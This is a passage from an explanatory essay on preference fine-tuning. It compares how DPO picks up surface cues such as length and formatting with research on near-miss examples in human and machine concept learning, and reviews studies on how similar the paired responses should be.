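With the 55% and 60% labels, both of the theorem's conditions hold. Winners have more of the surface cue on average, and the cue is correlated with the intended feature. But the surface weight is zero, because mean bias and leakage cancel exactly.

Moya and colleagues allow for such cases. In a footnote to the proof, they define "generically" as outside a set of measure zero, so averages drawn at random from a continuous range would have no chance of cancelling exactly. But raters do not produce averages at random. Suppose the chance of a correct label is $\tfrac12$ plus $\tfrac{a}{4}$ times the intended difference, for some constant $a$. Then $m_c = aC/2$ and $m_s = aK/2$, and the numerator of the formula is zero whatever the mix of pairs. For small gaps, this is the Bradley-Terry model with raters who judge only by the intended feature. The cases that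 "generically" excludes therefore include the ideal case that DPO's derivation assumes.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove a more general result without the straight-line approximation. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and the language model can represent the true scores, DPO with unlimited data recovers them, however often each pair occurs. If the language model cannot represent them, DPO finds the closest fit, which depends on how often each pair occurs.

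The theorem of Moya and colleagues is therefore best read as a result about misfit. One source of misfit is labels that do not become more reliable as the intended difference grows, as in the 55% example or in a training set that marks the larger model's response as better however small its advantage. Another is raters who favor the surface cue.

A third possible source of trouble, even with ideal labels, is a model with too little flexibility. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses whose true scores are 1, 2 and 3. Their model has only one adjustable parameter, so it can make the response scored 2 more likely only by making the response scored 3 less likely. If most comparisons are between the responses scored 1 and 2, DPO makes this trade. The best response becomes less likely than it was before training, and the average quality of the output falls.

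The theorem also doesn't establish how large the surface weight is, only that it is nonzero. If the raters in the three-pair example are right 58% of the time on (2, 0), the surface weight is 0.03, less than a fifth of the intended weight. If they are right 65% of the time, the surface weight is negative. To know whether the theorem matters for a particular set of pairs, a trainer would need to measure how the raters' reliability changes with the size of the intended difference.

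Even in the exceptional case, the surface weight is zero only at the end of training. The first update follows the average marked difference, and with the 55% and 60% labels it gives the surface cue one sixth as much weight as the intended feature. In one simulation by Moya and colleagues, the labels depended only on the intended features, which were correlated with the surface features. The surface weights overshot the predicted level, then drifted down, but were still above it after 15,000 steps. Stopping early may therefore leave a reliance on surface cues that longer training would have removed.

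### Why more data of the same kind does not help

Collecting more pairs of the same three kinds would not change the averages in the formula. With 55% labels throughout, three million pairs would give more precise estimates of the weights of 0.12 and 0.08 than three thousand would, but the model would be just as vulnerable to a reversed cue.

A second theorem by Moya and colleagues expresses this as a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible weights, measured by the DPO objective on the pairs it is given after training. The shortfall is at most the sum of an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term comes from having a finite sample, and its main part halves when the number of training pairs quadruples. The shift term comes from the difference between the training pairs and the later pairs, and it does not depend on the number of training pairs.

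The shift term, however, can reflect more than harm from surface cues. If long replies mostly win in training and mostly lose afterward, the best weights for the later pairs may penalize length. Even a model that ignored length would then have a shift term.

More data of the same kind does help when features are strongly but not perfectly correlated. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that separating such features takes a lot of data, and that no amount of data separates features that always occur together. Complete answers are rarely succinct, for example, so a dataset may contain few pairs that show which of the two properties raters value.

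In the false-date example, if every user in the training set has the year wrong, every update moves the weights on accuracy and contradiction by the same amount. If one user in ten has the year right, the weight on contradiction eventually falls to zero in the linear model, provided that the two responses in each pair always differ in accuracy by the same amount and the raters are equally reliable throughout. The fall is slow because training learns the sum of the two weights about nine times as fast as the difference between them.

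To test whether more data helps outside the linear model, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on simulated pairs. Each item had a hidden quality, ten intended features that reflected it, ten surface features correlated with it, and one further shortcut feature. A fixed random network scrambled all of these, so the inputs did not show which features were which. The researchers tested the trained network on pairs in which the surface cues pointed to the worse item. Its accuracy was about 25% whether it had trained on 2,000 pairs or 128,000. Adding ties, which a later section discusses, raised it to about 70%.

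An accuracy of 25% is well below chance, so the network was mostly following the surface cues. The noise scale was 1.0 for the intended features and 0.15 for the shortcut. In training, the shortcut predicted quality more precisely than all ten intended features together, so a larger sample could only provide more evidence that it was useful. The experiment shows that more data does not remove reliance on a cue this precise, though a weaker cue might have given a different curve.

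The labels in this experiment followed the Bradley-Terry model and depended only on quality. The exception did not apply because the network had no exact measure of quality. Language models are probably in a similar position. A model can represent the length of a reply precisely, but it often has only an uncertain estimate of whether the reply is true. Length can then gain weight as a stand-in for accuracy, even if the raters make no mistakes and never think about length.

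A linear version of the test is harder to explain. With training sets of 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy on reversed cues leveled off just below chance, although the stated rule for the labels uses only the intended features. By the argument about Bradley-Terry labels, the surface weights should have shrunk toward zero. The researchers capped the overall size of the weights, which may explain part of the result, because a cap can lead a model to spread weight over every feature that helps.

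### Where the linear picture stops

The straight-line approximation is good for small gaps. According to Moya and colleagues, its error is below 0.02 for scaled gaps of up to 1 and below 0.12 for gaps of up to 2. A gap of 1 corresponds to a reply that wins 73% of the time, so the formula suits labels that are nearly evenly split better than labels that nearly everyone agrees on. In their simulations, the formula underestimated the surface weights when gaps were larger. Scaling up all the weights by the same factor restored the fit in one such case.

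Larger gaps can also change the balance between the weights. If the raters in the three-pair example are right 90% of the time on every pair, the exact DPO loss is lowest at a ratio of about 0.65 to 0.35, close to the linear answer. If they are always right, the loss has no minimum, so the weights keep growing and their ratio slowly approaches that of the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every pair a gap of at least 1. Razin and colleagues use this known result in their analysis. For these three kinds of pair, the max-margin solution puts no weight on the surface cue, so the linear answer of 0.6 to 0.4 is wrong in the long run. In practice, training usually stops long before the weights get close to the max-margin ratio.

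The theory also assumes that the features are fixed. Fine-tuning changes a network's representations as well as the weights on them, and it could make accuracy easier to represent or length more prominent. Razin and colleagues let the representations change in their experiments, and the results still matched the theory's predictions, which is some evidence that the theory holds even when the features change.

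Moya and colleagues acknowledge that the clean split between intended features and surface cues is an idealization. Length, for example, is partly a surface cue and partly a result of including a caveat that the reader needs. The formula can predict how much weight training will give length, but someone still has to decide how much of that weight is a mistake.

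## How similar the two cases should be for a human learner

In the weighted-sum model, each pair shifts the weight of every feature on which its members differ, usually by a small amount. *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (Winston, 1970) introduced the near miss with a program that instead drew a firm conclusion from a single pair, as long as the two cases were almost the same. Because the program's rules are explicit, we can see why similarity might help a learner and under what conditions.

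### How a program learned what an arch is

The program learned about structures made of children's building blocks. For each scene, it built a network of objects and relations, such as one block supporting or touching another. Minsky and Papert (1971) describe a lesson of four scenes in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*.

| Scene | Teacher's label | Main difference from the current description | Change to the description |
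|---|---|---|---|
| Two upright blocks with a brick across the top | Arch | None yet | The program stores the network |
| The same, but the uprights touch | Not an arch | Contact | The uprights must not touch |
| The same blocks, but the uprights support nothing | Not an arch | No support | The uprights must support the top |
| A wedge on top instead of a brick | Arch | Shape of the top | The top can be any prism |

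By the end, the program's description of an arch amounts to a prism and two upright blocks that support it without touching each other.

The program learns by comparing each new scene with its current description of an arch. If the teacher says that the new scene is not an arch and the comparison finds only one difference, that difference must be the reason. The program marks a relation as required if only the arch has it, and as forbidden if only the near miss has it. Winston explains in *Lecture 15* of an MIT course that the loss of support appears twice in the network, once for each upright, but still counts as one kind of difference.

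In Winston's summary, near misses always narrow a description and examples always broaden it. When the teacher accepts an arch with a wedge as the top block, the program searches its memory for the smallest class that includes both bricks and wedges, and finds "prism". If the top had been a pyramid, the program would have needed the broader class "object". A learner of this kind needs both near misses and examples, because near misses alone could not teach it that the shape of the top block can vary.

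A learner can validly conclude that the only difference between two examples is the reason for their different labels if the labels are correct and the description includes everything that matters. The second condition is harder to meet. Winston's networks leave out marks on the surface of the blocks, so a scratch on an upright would not affect the lesson. But a learner who notices scratches would see a second difference that the teacher does not.

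The program needs a ranking of differences by importance to handle several at once. Minsky and Papert suggest that in the world of blocks, support and contact should outrank color, but they expect other subjects to need other rankings. They also warn that presenting examples in the wrong order can mislead the program, or a child, so badly that the teacher has to return to an earlier stage of the lesson.

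### Near misses in a model of human comparison

Winston's program depended on a teacher who picked every near miss and knew how the program would describe it. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2010), in *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses*, built a program that used the Structure-Mapping Engine to find near misses itself. It learned concepts such as arch, bridge and triangle from labeled sketches. For each new sketch, it searched its memory for a similar one with a different label. If the Engine's similarity score for the two passed a threshold of 0.75, where 1 is a perfect match, the program treated them as a near miss. It then treated anything found only in the category member as a possible requirement, and anything found only in the nonmember as a possible reason for exclusion.

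The method went wrong on one of these pairs, in which the arch had a wedge on top, while the other sketch had a block on top and uprights that touched. The program treated every difference in a near miss as important, so it inferred that all arches need a wedge on top. It dropped this requirement only after comparing the arch with another arch that had a block on top.

The researchers tested the program on 44 sketches, 16 of which were decoys such as false arches. They trained it on 33 sketches and tested it on the other 11, and did this four times so that every sketch was tested once. The program classified 79% of the sketches correctly using similarity alone and 86% with near misses. The number of sketches it wrongly accepted fell from eight to two, but the number it wrongly rejected rose from one to four. The net gain was only three sketches, and some of the new requirements were too strict.

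*Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses* (McLure, Friedman and Forbus, 2015) tested a later version on two tasks. When the task was to give each of 44 sketches one of six labels or none, accuracy was 55% without near misses and about 62% with them. When the task was to classify 60 regions of a strategy-game map as straits, bays, islands and so on, the best accuracy was 62% without near misses and 77% with them. Both map figures are the highest over a range of similarity thresholds, so accuracy might be lower with a threshold chosen in advance.

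The results show that near misses can help a learner that aligns cases as structure-mapping theory describes, but not that people learn from near misses in the same way.

### Two model buildings in a museum

Gick and Paterson (1992) studied whether contrasting examples help people learn a schema and transfer it to new problems. *The Role of Difference-Detection in Learning Contrastive Categories* (Smith and Gentner, 2014) cites that study as evidence that people learn better by comparing two cases that are identical except for a crucial difference in structure. To find out how much the similarity contributes, an experimenter has to keep the crucial difference fixed and vary how similar the cases are in other respects.

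Gentner, Levine and colleagues (2015) did this at the Chicago Children's Museum in *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison*, the study that Zheng and colleagues describe. Families there build model skyscrapers, which tend to tilt or collapse as they get taller. The researchers wanted children to learn that a diagonal brace makes a frame stable. A square frame can lean into a rhombus, but a diagonal brace divides it into triangles, which cannot change shape unless a side changes length. They randomly assigned children aged six to eight to three groups and analyzed the results of 110 of them.

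In two of the groups, each child compared a pair of model buildings about two feet tall. One had diagonal pieces inside, and the other had horizontal pieces. In the high-similarity pair, the two buildings were otherwise the same. In the low-similarity pair, they also differed in width, and beams stuck out from one of them. The child guessed which building was stronger and then wiggled both to find out. The experimenter confirmed the right answer but did not mention the diagonal pieces. The lesson took two or three minutes. The third group had no lesson.

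Every child then spent 12 to 15 minutes building a skyscraper with their family. Afterwards, an experimenter took each child aside, showed them a wobbly one-story frame and offered one long beam to make it stable.

| Group | Children who placed a brace while building with their family | Odds of bracing the wobbly frame, relative to no lesson |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity | 8 of 30 | 4.4 |
| Low similarity | 12 of 31 | 1.6 |
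| No lesson | 2 of 30 | 1 |

The counts cover the 91 children with usable video. The odds come from the study's statistical model of the repair task, which adjusts for age and sex.

On the repair task, children who had seen the similar buildings did better than both other groups. Children who had seen the dissimilar buildings did not do reliably better than those who had no lesson. But the difference between the similar and dissimilar groups only just reached statistical significance. The odds of success were 2.7 times as high with the similar pair as with the dissimilar pair, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to about 7, so the true benefit of similarity could be anything from almost nothing to very large.

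In the family session, both lessons helped, and the difference between them was not reliable. If anything, children who saw the dissimilar pair did better. Gentner and colleagues consider the repair task the purer measure of what a child knows, because the child does it alone. The repair task is also closer to the lesson, since the experimenter points out a wobble and hands over the piece that can fix it.

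Parents' words may also have made up for the harder comparison. Of the 12 children in the low-similarity group who placed a brace, 10 did so after a parent had used a word for diagonal bracing, such as "angle" or "criss-cross", compared with only 2 of the 8 in the high-similarity group. The numbers are small, but a well-chosen word may help children notice a difference that is hard to see in a poorly matched pair.

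The comparison with the untrained group may also make the lessons look slightly more effective than they were. The researchers excluded eight children who still couldn't tell which building was stronger after wiggling both, a test the untrained children never took.

### Easy matching or fewer distractions

Similarity could have helped these children in two ways. Similar buildings have parts that are easier to match, and they have fewer other differences to distract a child from the diagonal. The low-similarity pair was worse in both respects. Gentner and colleagues favor the matching explanation but acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of the number of differences.

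How to design a pair depends on which explanation is right. If the main problem is that learners struggle to match the two cases, the cases can differ in many ways as long as learners can see which parts correspond. If the main problem is that irrelevant differences distract learners, the designer has to remove those differences even when the cases are easy to match.

Some evidence supports the matching explanation. Smith and Gentner describe an experiment by Kurtz and Gentner in which people looked for an error in a drawing of a skeleton. People found the error faster when they could compare the skeleton with a correct one in the same orientation than when the correct one was a mirror image. Reversing the skeleton makes its parts harder to match but does not change the anatomy. However, the experiment measured how quickly people found the error, not what they learned.

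Smith and Gentner studied learning with pairs that people can't match at a glance. They recruited 152 adults online to learn the difference between positive feedback, which amplifies a change, and negative feedback, which counteracts it. Each person read two short passages from the same field. In one pair, one passage described a tumor that produces growth hormones, which make the body produce more cancer cells, which leads to more hormones. The other described healthy cells, which release chemicals that slow growth as the number of cells rises. The passages were labeled only "System A" and "System B". Half the participants wrote down important similarities before listing differences, and the other half listed only differences.

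Fifty-seven percent of those who began with similarities identified the key difference, compared with 28% of the others. Both groups read the same passages, so the number of irrelevant differences can't explain this result. Extra time might explain it, because listing similarities was an additional task and the others did nothing in its place.

Everyone then classified 16 new scenarios, four from the field they had read about and twelve from three other fields. People who had identified the key difference got 79% right, compared with 52% for people who had missed it. This large gap doesn't prove that noticing the difference caused the better scores, because more careful readers would probably do better at both tasks.

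The instruction to list similarities first had a much smaller effect on classification test scores. A statistical analysis estimated that it raised scores by 8.3 percentage points by helping people notice the key difference and lowered them by 5.2 points in other ways, though the loss was not statistically reliable. Together, these estimates imply that people who listed similarities first scored only about 3 points higher. The experiment is therefore good evidence that looking for similarities helps people find an important difference, but weak evidence that it improves their later judgments.

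An experiment could test whether irrelevant differences hinder learning by distracting children or by making the parts of two model buildings harder to match. Painting every beam of one building a different color would add many irrelevant differences without making the parts much harder to match. If children still learned about the brace, a designer of comparison pairs could worry less about removing every irrelevant difference.

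### When a close match is not enough

A near miss can't teach a feature that the learner doesn't perceive. Gentner and colleagues cite studies from 1970 in which preschool children had trouble copying a diagonal line of checkers on a board but easily copied vertical and horizontal lines. Such a child might compare two almost identical buildings and still not notice the one difference between them.

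Other learners notice the right difference along with several others and can't tell which one matters. The sketch program had this problem with the wedge. The near-miss pair about the Berlin Wall creates the same problem, and making the two replies more similar would not solve it, because the accurate reply would still be the one that contradicts the user.

A distinction that depends on many features requires many near misses, because each near miss can isolate only one feature. Winston's program needed one near miss to learn that an arch's uprights must support the top and another to learn that the uprights must not touch. If a single counterexample had broken both rules, the program could not have determined whether breaking just one was enough to rule out an arch.

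Some categories also have different requirements for different kinds of members. Suppose a learner compares a suspension bridge with a similar structure that has no cables and is not a bridge. Under Winston's rule, the learner would conclude that every bridge must have cables, which would exclude beam bridges. Both programs by McLure and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar examples and keeping separate requirements for each group.

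People also seem to learn mainly the boundary that a contrast shows them. In *The role of contrast in category learning*, Altenhof and Lupyan (2025) taught 223 students four invented categories of shapes. The categories formed a circle, so each had two neighbors. During training, students chose which of two shapes matched a label. For each label, the wrong shape always came from the same neighboring category. For example, some students saw category A only alongside B, while others saw it only alongside D.

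In a later test, students chose a label for each shape. The study's estimates imply that roughly 53% of their errors were the neighboring category they had not seen contrasted with the correct one, and roughly 38% were the neighbor they had seen contrasted with it. The shapes were less evenly spaced in appearance than intended, but the contrasts and the starting points on the circle varied between students, which should reduce the effect of this flaw.

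Contrast also helped less with unfamiliar cases. The students had trained only on typical shapes. In a final test where they chose between two shapes, they did better on contrasts they had practiced, but this advantage was smaller when the test included less typical shapes. Altenhof and Lupyan had thought the advantage might be larger for those shapes, since learning that an A is not a B might be most useful for an A that looks like a B. They note that familiarity with the typical shapes could explain their result.

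A learner can also mistake a detail of the example for the lesson. If the two replies about the Wall are described only by the year each gives, Winston's rule makes "1989" a requirement for a good reply, which is right for that question but useless for questions about anything else. A learner who doesn't already know that the year in a reply can be right or wrong would need pairs about other events to learn that the good reply is the accurate one.

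Smith and Gentner also suspect that highly similar cases may limit transfer. Their experiment did not vary similarity, but it offers some evidence on how people's descriptions of a difference relate to transfer. Among people who found the key difference, those who described the overall outcome, such as one system staying in balance while the other runs out of control, did better on new fields than those who described the individual causal steps. It made no reliable difference whether they used abstract terms or referred to details such as cells, but only 17% of the descriptions were abstract, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect.

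### Choosing a pair for a first lesson

For someone new to a distinction, the two cases should match part by part, and the difference that matters should be the only one the learner is likely to notice. A designer can check this in advance by asking a few people who know about as much as the learner to list the differences they see. Each additional requirement needs its own near miss, and incidental details should change between pairs so that learners don't mistake them for part of the lesson.

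Some distinctions, such as the one between positive and negative feedback, are hard to isolate in a pair of near-identical cases. For these, the best option is to give learners a moderately similar pair and ask them to write down what the cases have in common before looking for differences.

The evidence best supports choosing highly similar cases when learners can already perceive the relevant feature, get feedback on which case is which, and soon afterwards face a task much like the lesson. The museum study met these conditions, but highly similar cases helped on only one of two tasks. Gentner and colleagues leave open how long such learning lasts. If learners must apply the distinction in unfamiliar settings, these experiments give little reason to keep every pair as similar as the first.

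## How similar the two responses should be in fine-tuning

A trainer who wants a language model to value accuracy must decide how similar the two responses in a pair should otherwise be, a choice the museum study also involved. The inaccurate response can be a light edit of the accurate one, or the two can be written independently. The weighted-sum model predicts that the light edit will work better, and most experiments with preference pairs support this. But very similar pairs can also cause a failure in DPO that has no obvious counterpart in human learning.

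### Three ways to measure similarity

Researchers may mean different things when they call two responses similar. Many count shared words. Jaccard similarity, for example, is the number of distinct words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in at least one. Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other.

Other studies measure similarity by comparing the probabilities that the model gives the two responses before training. Two responses can be about equally probable even if they share almost no words. Structural alignment, which matters in research on human learning, is another kind of similarity that depends on whether the parts of the two responses play the same roles.

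The table compares four replies with "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989." The probability entries are guesses about a model that knows the date.

| Other reply | Shared words | Probability | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1991." | All but one | Much lower | Same |
| "It was late 1991 when the Wall came down." | Few | Much lower | Nearly the same |
| "November fell in the Berlin 1989 Wall." | All | Much lower | Scrambled |
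| "You mean 1989, not 1991." | One | Could be similar | Different |

A trainer who selects pairs by shared words would keep a pair in which one response is a scrambled copy of the other. The trainer might drop a pair in which one response rewords the other and gives a false date, even though a person could easily compare the two.

### Small edits that flip a label

Researchers tried near misses on text classifiers several years before DPO. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make negative film reviews positive and positive ones negative, changing only what was necessary. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Researchers call such data counterfactually augmented because each edited text shows what the original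 might have looked like with a different label.

When Kaushik and colleagues trained a small neural network on the original reviews, it classified 79.3% of new original reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of revised ones. When they trained it on the revised reviews alone, it classified 89.1% of revised reviews correctly, but only 62.5% of originals. Training on both raised its accuracy to 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on revised reviews.

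Combining the original and revised reviews works because the workers changed the verdict and left the rest alone. If a worker reverses the verdict on a horror film, the word "horror" appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so it no longer predicts the label. This experiment did test generalization under changed cues, since the revised reviews pair the same cues with the opposite verdict. The benefit may be smaller for stronger models, however, since BERT, a larger pretrained network, lost less accuracy on the revised reviews when trained only on the originals.

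The same process can also hide features that matter. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example from a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second, "the two children near the lady are eating something", follows from it. A worker can turn the second sentence into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". If every worker edits the verb, a model can learn to check only verbs, and it will then miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three". The number of children appears equally often with both labels, just as "horror" does, so it looks irrelevant in the training data.

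Joshi and He worked out when training a linear model on edited pairs gives a worse model than training on ordinary data. They scaled the intended features so that their combined squared strength was 1. Under their assumptions, edited pairs are worse if the features that workers edited account for less than about 0.77 of that total. Workers who edit only the most obvious feature could easily fall short of this.

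They also tested the idea by training RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on different sets of 1,400 examples. One set contained ordinary examples, and another contained 700 originals and 700 edits in which workers had only inserted words.

| Type of edit in the test | Trained on ordinary examples | Trained on insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 74.9% | 79.3% |
| Replaced words | 75.2% | 67.8% |
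| Changed negation | 69.3% | 55.0% |

Training on insertions improved performance on insertions but worsened it on the other types of edit. Mixing more types of edit into a training set of the same size raised accuracy on a different dataset.

The workers' habits also strengthened a surface cue. Sentences with "not" or "no" were even more likely to be contradictions in the edited data than in the original data. On test examples designed to break that link, models trained on edited data scored 49.6%, and models trained on ordinary data scored 57.5%.

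Other studies of classifiers also give little support for minimal edits. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) found that adding edited examples improved accuracy on new kinds of text, but no more than adding a similar number of ordinary examples. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) describes a program that makes larger, looser edits to film reviews. Classifiers trained on its output matched or beat those trained on the output of programs that make minimal edits. They also beat classifiers trained on the crowd workers' edits on most tests with unfamiliar kinds of review.

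These experiments are a reason to vary the edits from one pair to the next, much as Winston's program needed a separate near miss for each requirement. They are weaker evidence about how similar the two responses in a preference pair should be, because the classifiers learned from each text separately and not from the difference between two texts.

### Revising an answer or writing a new one

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, built preference pairs by revising a model's answers. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts, then asked a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, to improve each answer while changing little. They used the revision as the preferred response and the original as the rejected one.

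Three other datasets built from the same prompts served as comparisons. In one, GPT-4-turbo wrote a completely new answer, which always counted as the better one. In another, Llama wrote two answers and GPT-4-turbo chose between them. The third used existing pairs that other models had written and judged.

They trained on each dataset with DPO and with several alternatives, including one of their own called APO-zero. Its loss on a pair is

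$$-\sigma\big(\beta\,s(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\,s(y_l)\big),$$

where $s$ is the same shift in log-probability as in DPO. DPO's loss falls whenever the gap between the two shifts widens, even if both responses become less likely. With APO-zero, a rise in the winner's probability and a fall in the loser's each lower the loss separately.

The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is an average over 18 checkpoints from one training run, and each cell gives the figures for the June and August 2024 versions of the benchmark.

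| Source of the pairs | Shared words (Jaccard) | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's answer | 43% | −1.7, +2.8 | +2.9, +4.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo writes a new answer | 24% | −6.9, −4.4 | −2.7, −12.0 |
| Llama writes both answers | 39% | +0.6, +2.7 | 0.0, +2.2 |
| Other models write both answers | 18% | −0.7, +2.9 | −2.0, +1.3 |

The most useful comparison is between GPT-4-turbo's revisions and its new answers, because the same strong model wrote every preferred answer. With DPO, training on the revisions gave scores about 5 points higher on one version of the benchmark and 7 points higher on the other. When D'Oosterlinck and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the new answers alone, without the rejected ones, its average score rose slightly. The damage therefore came from the contrast between the new and rejected answers, which differed in many ways unrelated to quality.

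This is the closest preference-training equivalent of the museum experiment, but it is less well controlled, because a new answer may differ from the original in both quality and writing style. With DPO, training on the revised pairs also worked no better than training on pairs in which Llama wrote both answers. The 7.65-point improvement that the researchers emphasize comes from training with APO-zero and selecting whichever of the 18 checkpoints scored highest on the June version, so it overstates the improvement a trainer should expect.

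The revisions were also far from minimal. They differed from the originals by an average of 1,108 characters, and GPT-4-turbo was instructed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement at once. In one example, it corrected the number of Parisian restaurants in a table from two to three, but also added a remark about the city being a culinary capital. Some of this excess seems to have carried over to the trained model. Its responses to a set of chat prompts were an average of 966 characters longer after DPO on the revised pairs, and 341 characters longer after DPO on pairs of Llama's own answers.

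### Useful difference per unit of distance

An edit can be small because it removes irrelevant differences or because it barely changes the quality. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, proposed a score that tries to tell these cases apart. The name stands for Distance Calibrated Reward Margin, and the formula is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the scores that an existing reward model gives the two responses, $e_\Delta$ is their edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the gap between their log-probabilities under the model before training. The numerator is zero if the reward model rates the responses equally. A pair gets a high score if its responses differ a lot in quality relative to how much they differ in wording and probability. The formula doesn't measure whether the responses share a structure.

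Huang and Goyal used DPO to train three small language models on three kinds of dataset. In same-source datasets, one model wrote five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. In judged two-source datasets, two models wrote one response each, and the reward model picked the better one. In fixed two-source datasets, the generally stronger model's response was always labeled as better.

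The table gives results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. The last column shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's response to GPT-4's on AlpacaEval, a set of chat prompts, after a correction for response length. The model scored 12.6% before training.

| Dataset | Edit distance | Log-probability gap | Reward margin (×100) | DCRM (rescaled) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source: LLaMA-2 itself | 427 | 32 | 2.82 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
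| Same source: Gemma-2-9B | 370 | 92 | 1.70 | 2.87 | 15.9% |
| Same source: Mistral-7B | 526 | 159 | 2.13 | 1.59 | 15.5% |
| Gemma and Mistral, judged | 542 | 226 | 2.03 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| Gemma and Mistral, Gemma always wins | 542 | 226 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

Across these and further training sets, a set's average DCRM correlated at 0.59 with the improvement on AlpacaEval. The correlation was 0.43 for reward margin alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the probability gap. Sets with closer pairs therefore tended to show more improvement, but DCRM predicted improvement only slightly better than the probability gap did. On two other chat benchmarks, DCRM's correlations with improvement were 0.49 and 0.20.

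These correlations can't show that closeness caused the improvement. The pairs with the smallest probability gap were also the ones LLaMA-2 had written, and a model may learn more from its own responses for reasons other than closeness.

Choosing different pairs from the same pool of responses is a better test. Huang and Goyal had Gemma and Mistral write several responses to each prompt, then paired one response from each model. Choosing the pair with the largest reward margin gave win rates of 16.2% for LLaMA-2 and 21.7% for the smaller LLaMA-3.2, compared with 16.8% and 24.5% for the pair with the highest DCRM. When the pairs came from LLaMA-2's own responses, however, both rules gave win rates of about 22.4%.

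When the researchers instead ignored the reward margin and picked the closest pairs from LLaMA-2's own responses, the win rate fell to 14.8%. The two closest responses to a prompt are often about equally good, so a model learns little from a label on them. A near miss needs a large difference on the feature that matters, and selecting only for closeness tends to exclude pairs with that difference.

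The data are weaker evidence about true near misses, because the pairs were all fairly long and loosely matched. Even the closest dataset with reported statistics had an average edit distance of 197 tokens. The DCRM formula would also give near misses extreme scores. With a reward margin of 0.02, a pair that differs by one token and has a log-probability gap of 1 would score about 150 times as high as a pair with the average distances of LLaMA-2's own responses. A trainer who relied on DCRM would therefore select almost any tiny edit that raised the reward model's score.

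### Habits picked up from the stronger writer

A model trained on loosely matched pairs can learn their differences in formatting. In the fixed two-source dataset, Gemma's responses were always the preferred ones, and they used more emojis, bold text and bullet points than Mistral's. After training, LLaMA-2 used all three much more often. Of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most, five were parts of emojis and most of the others were formatting marks. LLaMA-2's win rate without the correction for length fell from 10.4% to 9.0%.

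Something similar happened in mathematics when Huang and Goyal trained LLaMA-2 to prefer solutions written by people over its own. The human solutions contained more digits. After training, the model also wrote more digits, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations, and its accuracy on new problems fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

To see how far such habits reflect the training data, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the two responses in each of a sample of pairs. Improvements in qualities such as correctness or helpfulness made up 42% of the differences in LLaMA-2's own pairs and 36% in the fixed dataset. The researchers then compared the model's responses before and after training in the same way. Improvements made up 30% of the differences when the model was trained on its own pairs and 19% when it was trained on the fixed dataset, so the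 gap grew from 6 percentage points in the data to 11 in the model's behavior.

These results fit the update rule for the weighted-sum model. But AlpacaEval and the other two chat benchmarks measure only the quality of ordinary conversation. They don't show what a model would do if, for example, the response with bullet points were the inaccurate one.

### Changing one quality at a time

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) came closer to making deliberate near misses in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. Their method, Crome, trains reward models on ordinary preference pairs and two new types of pair.

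For the first type, called causal pairs, a language model lists five qualities that should determine how good an answer is, such as factuality and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of these qualities and leave the rest alone. For example, it might take an accurate reply about the Berlin Wall and make only the date wrong. The better version is the preferred answer in the pair.

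A rewrite rarely changes only one thing. An answer that becomes clearer may also become longer, so the reward model could learn to favor length. The second type of pair is meant to prevent this. Srivastava and colleagues took two answers to one question and placed them under an unrelated question. Both replies about the Wall might appear under a request for a soup recipe, where neither is any use. The label is a tie, and the loss on such a pair is

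$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

The tied pairs teach only that a longer answer is no better when both answers are irrelevant. A flexible network could learn this and still favor longer answers when they address the question.

Even so, the method improved performance when surface features changed. The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM, an earlier method, also adds about the same number of artificial pairs but doesn't edit individual qualities.

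| Training method | Data like the training set | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

RewardBench tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher in chat, safety and reasoning. reWordBench alters the same material. Some alterations paraphrase the text or add typos, and others are more adversarial, such as adding the comment "bad" after every line of the correct program. Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt reWordBench from its published description because the original was not public.

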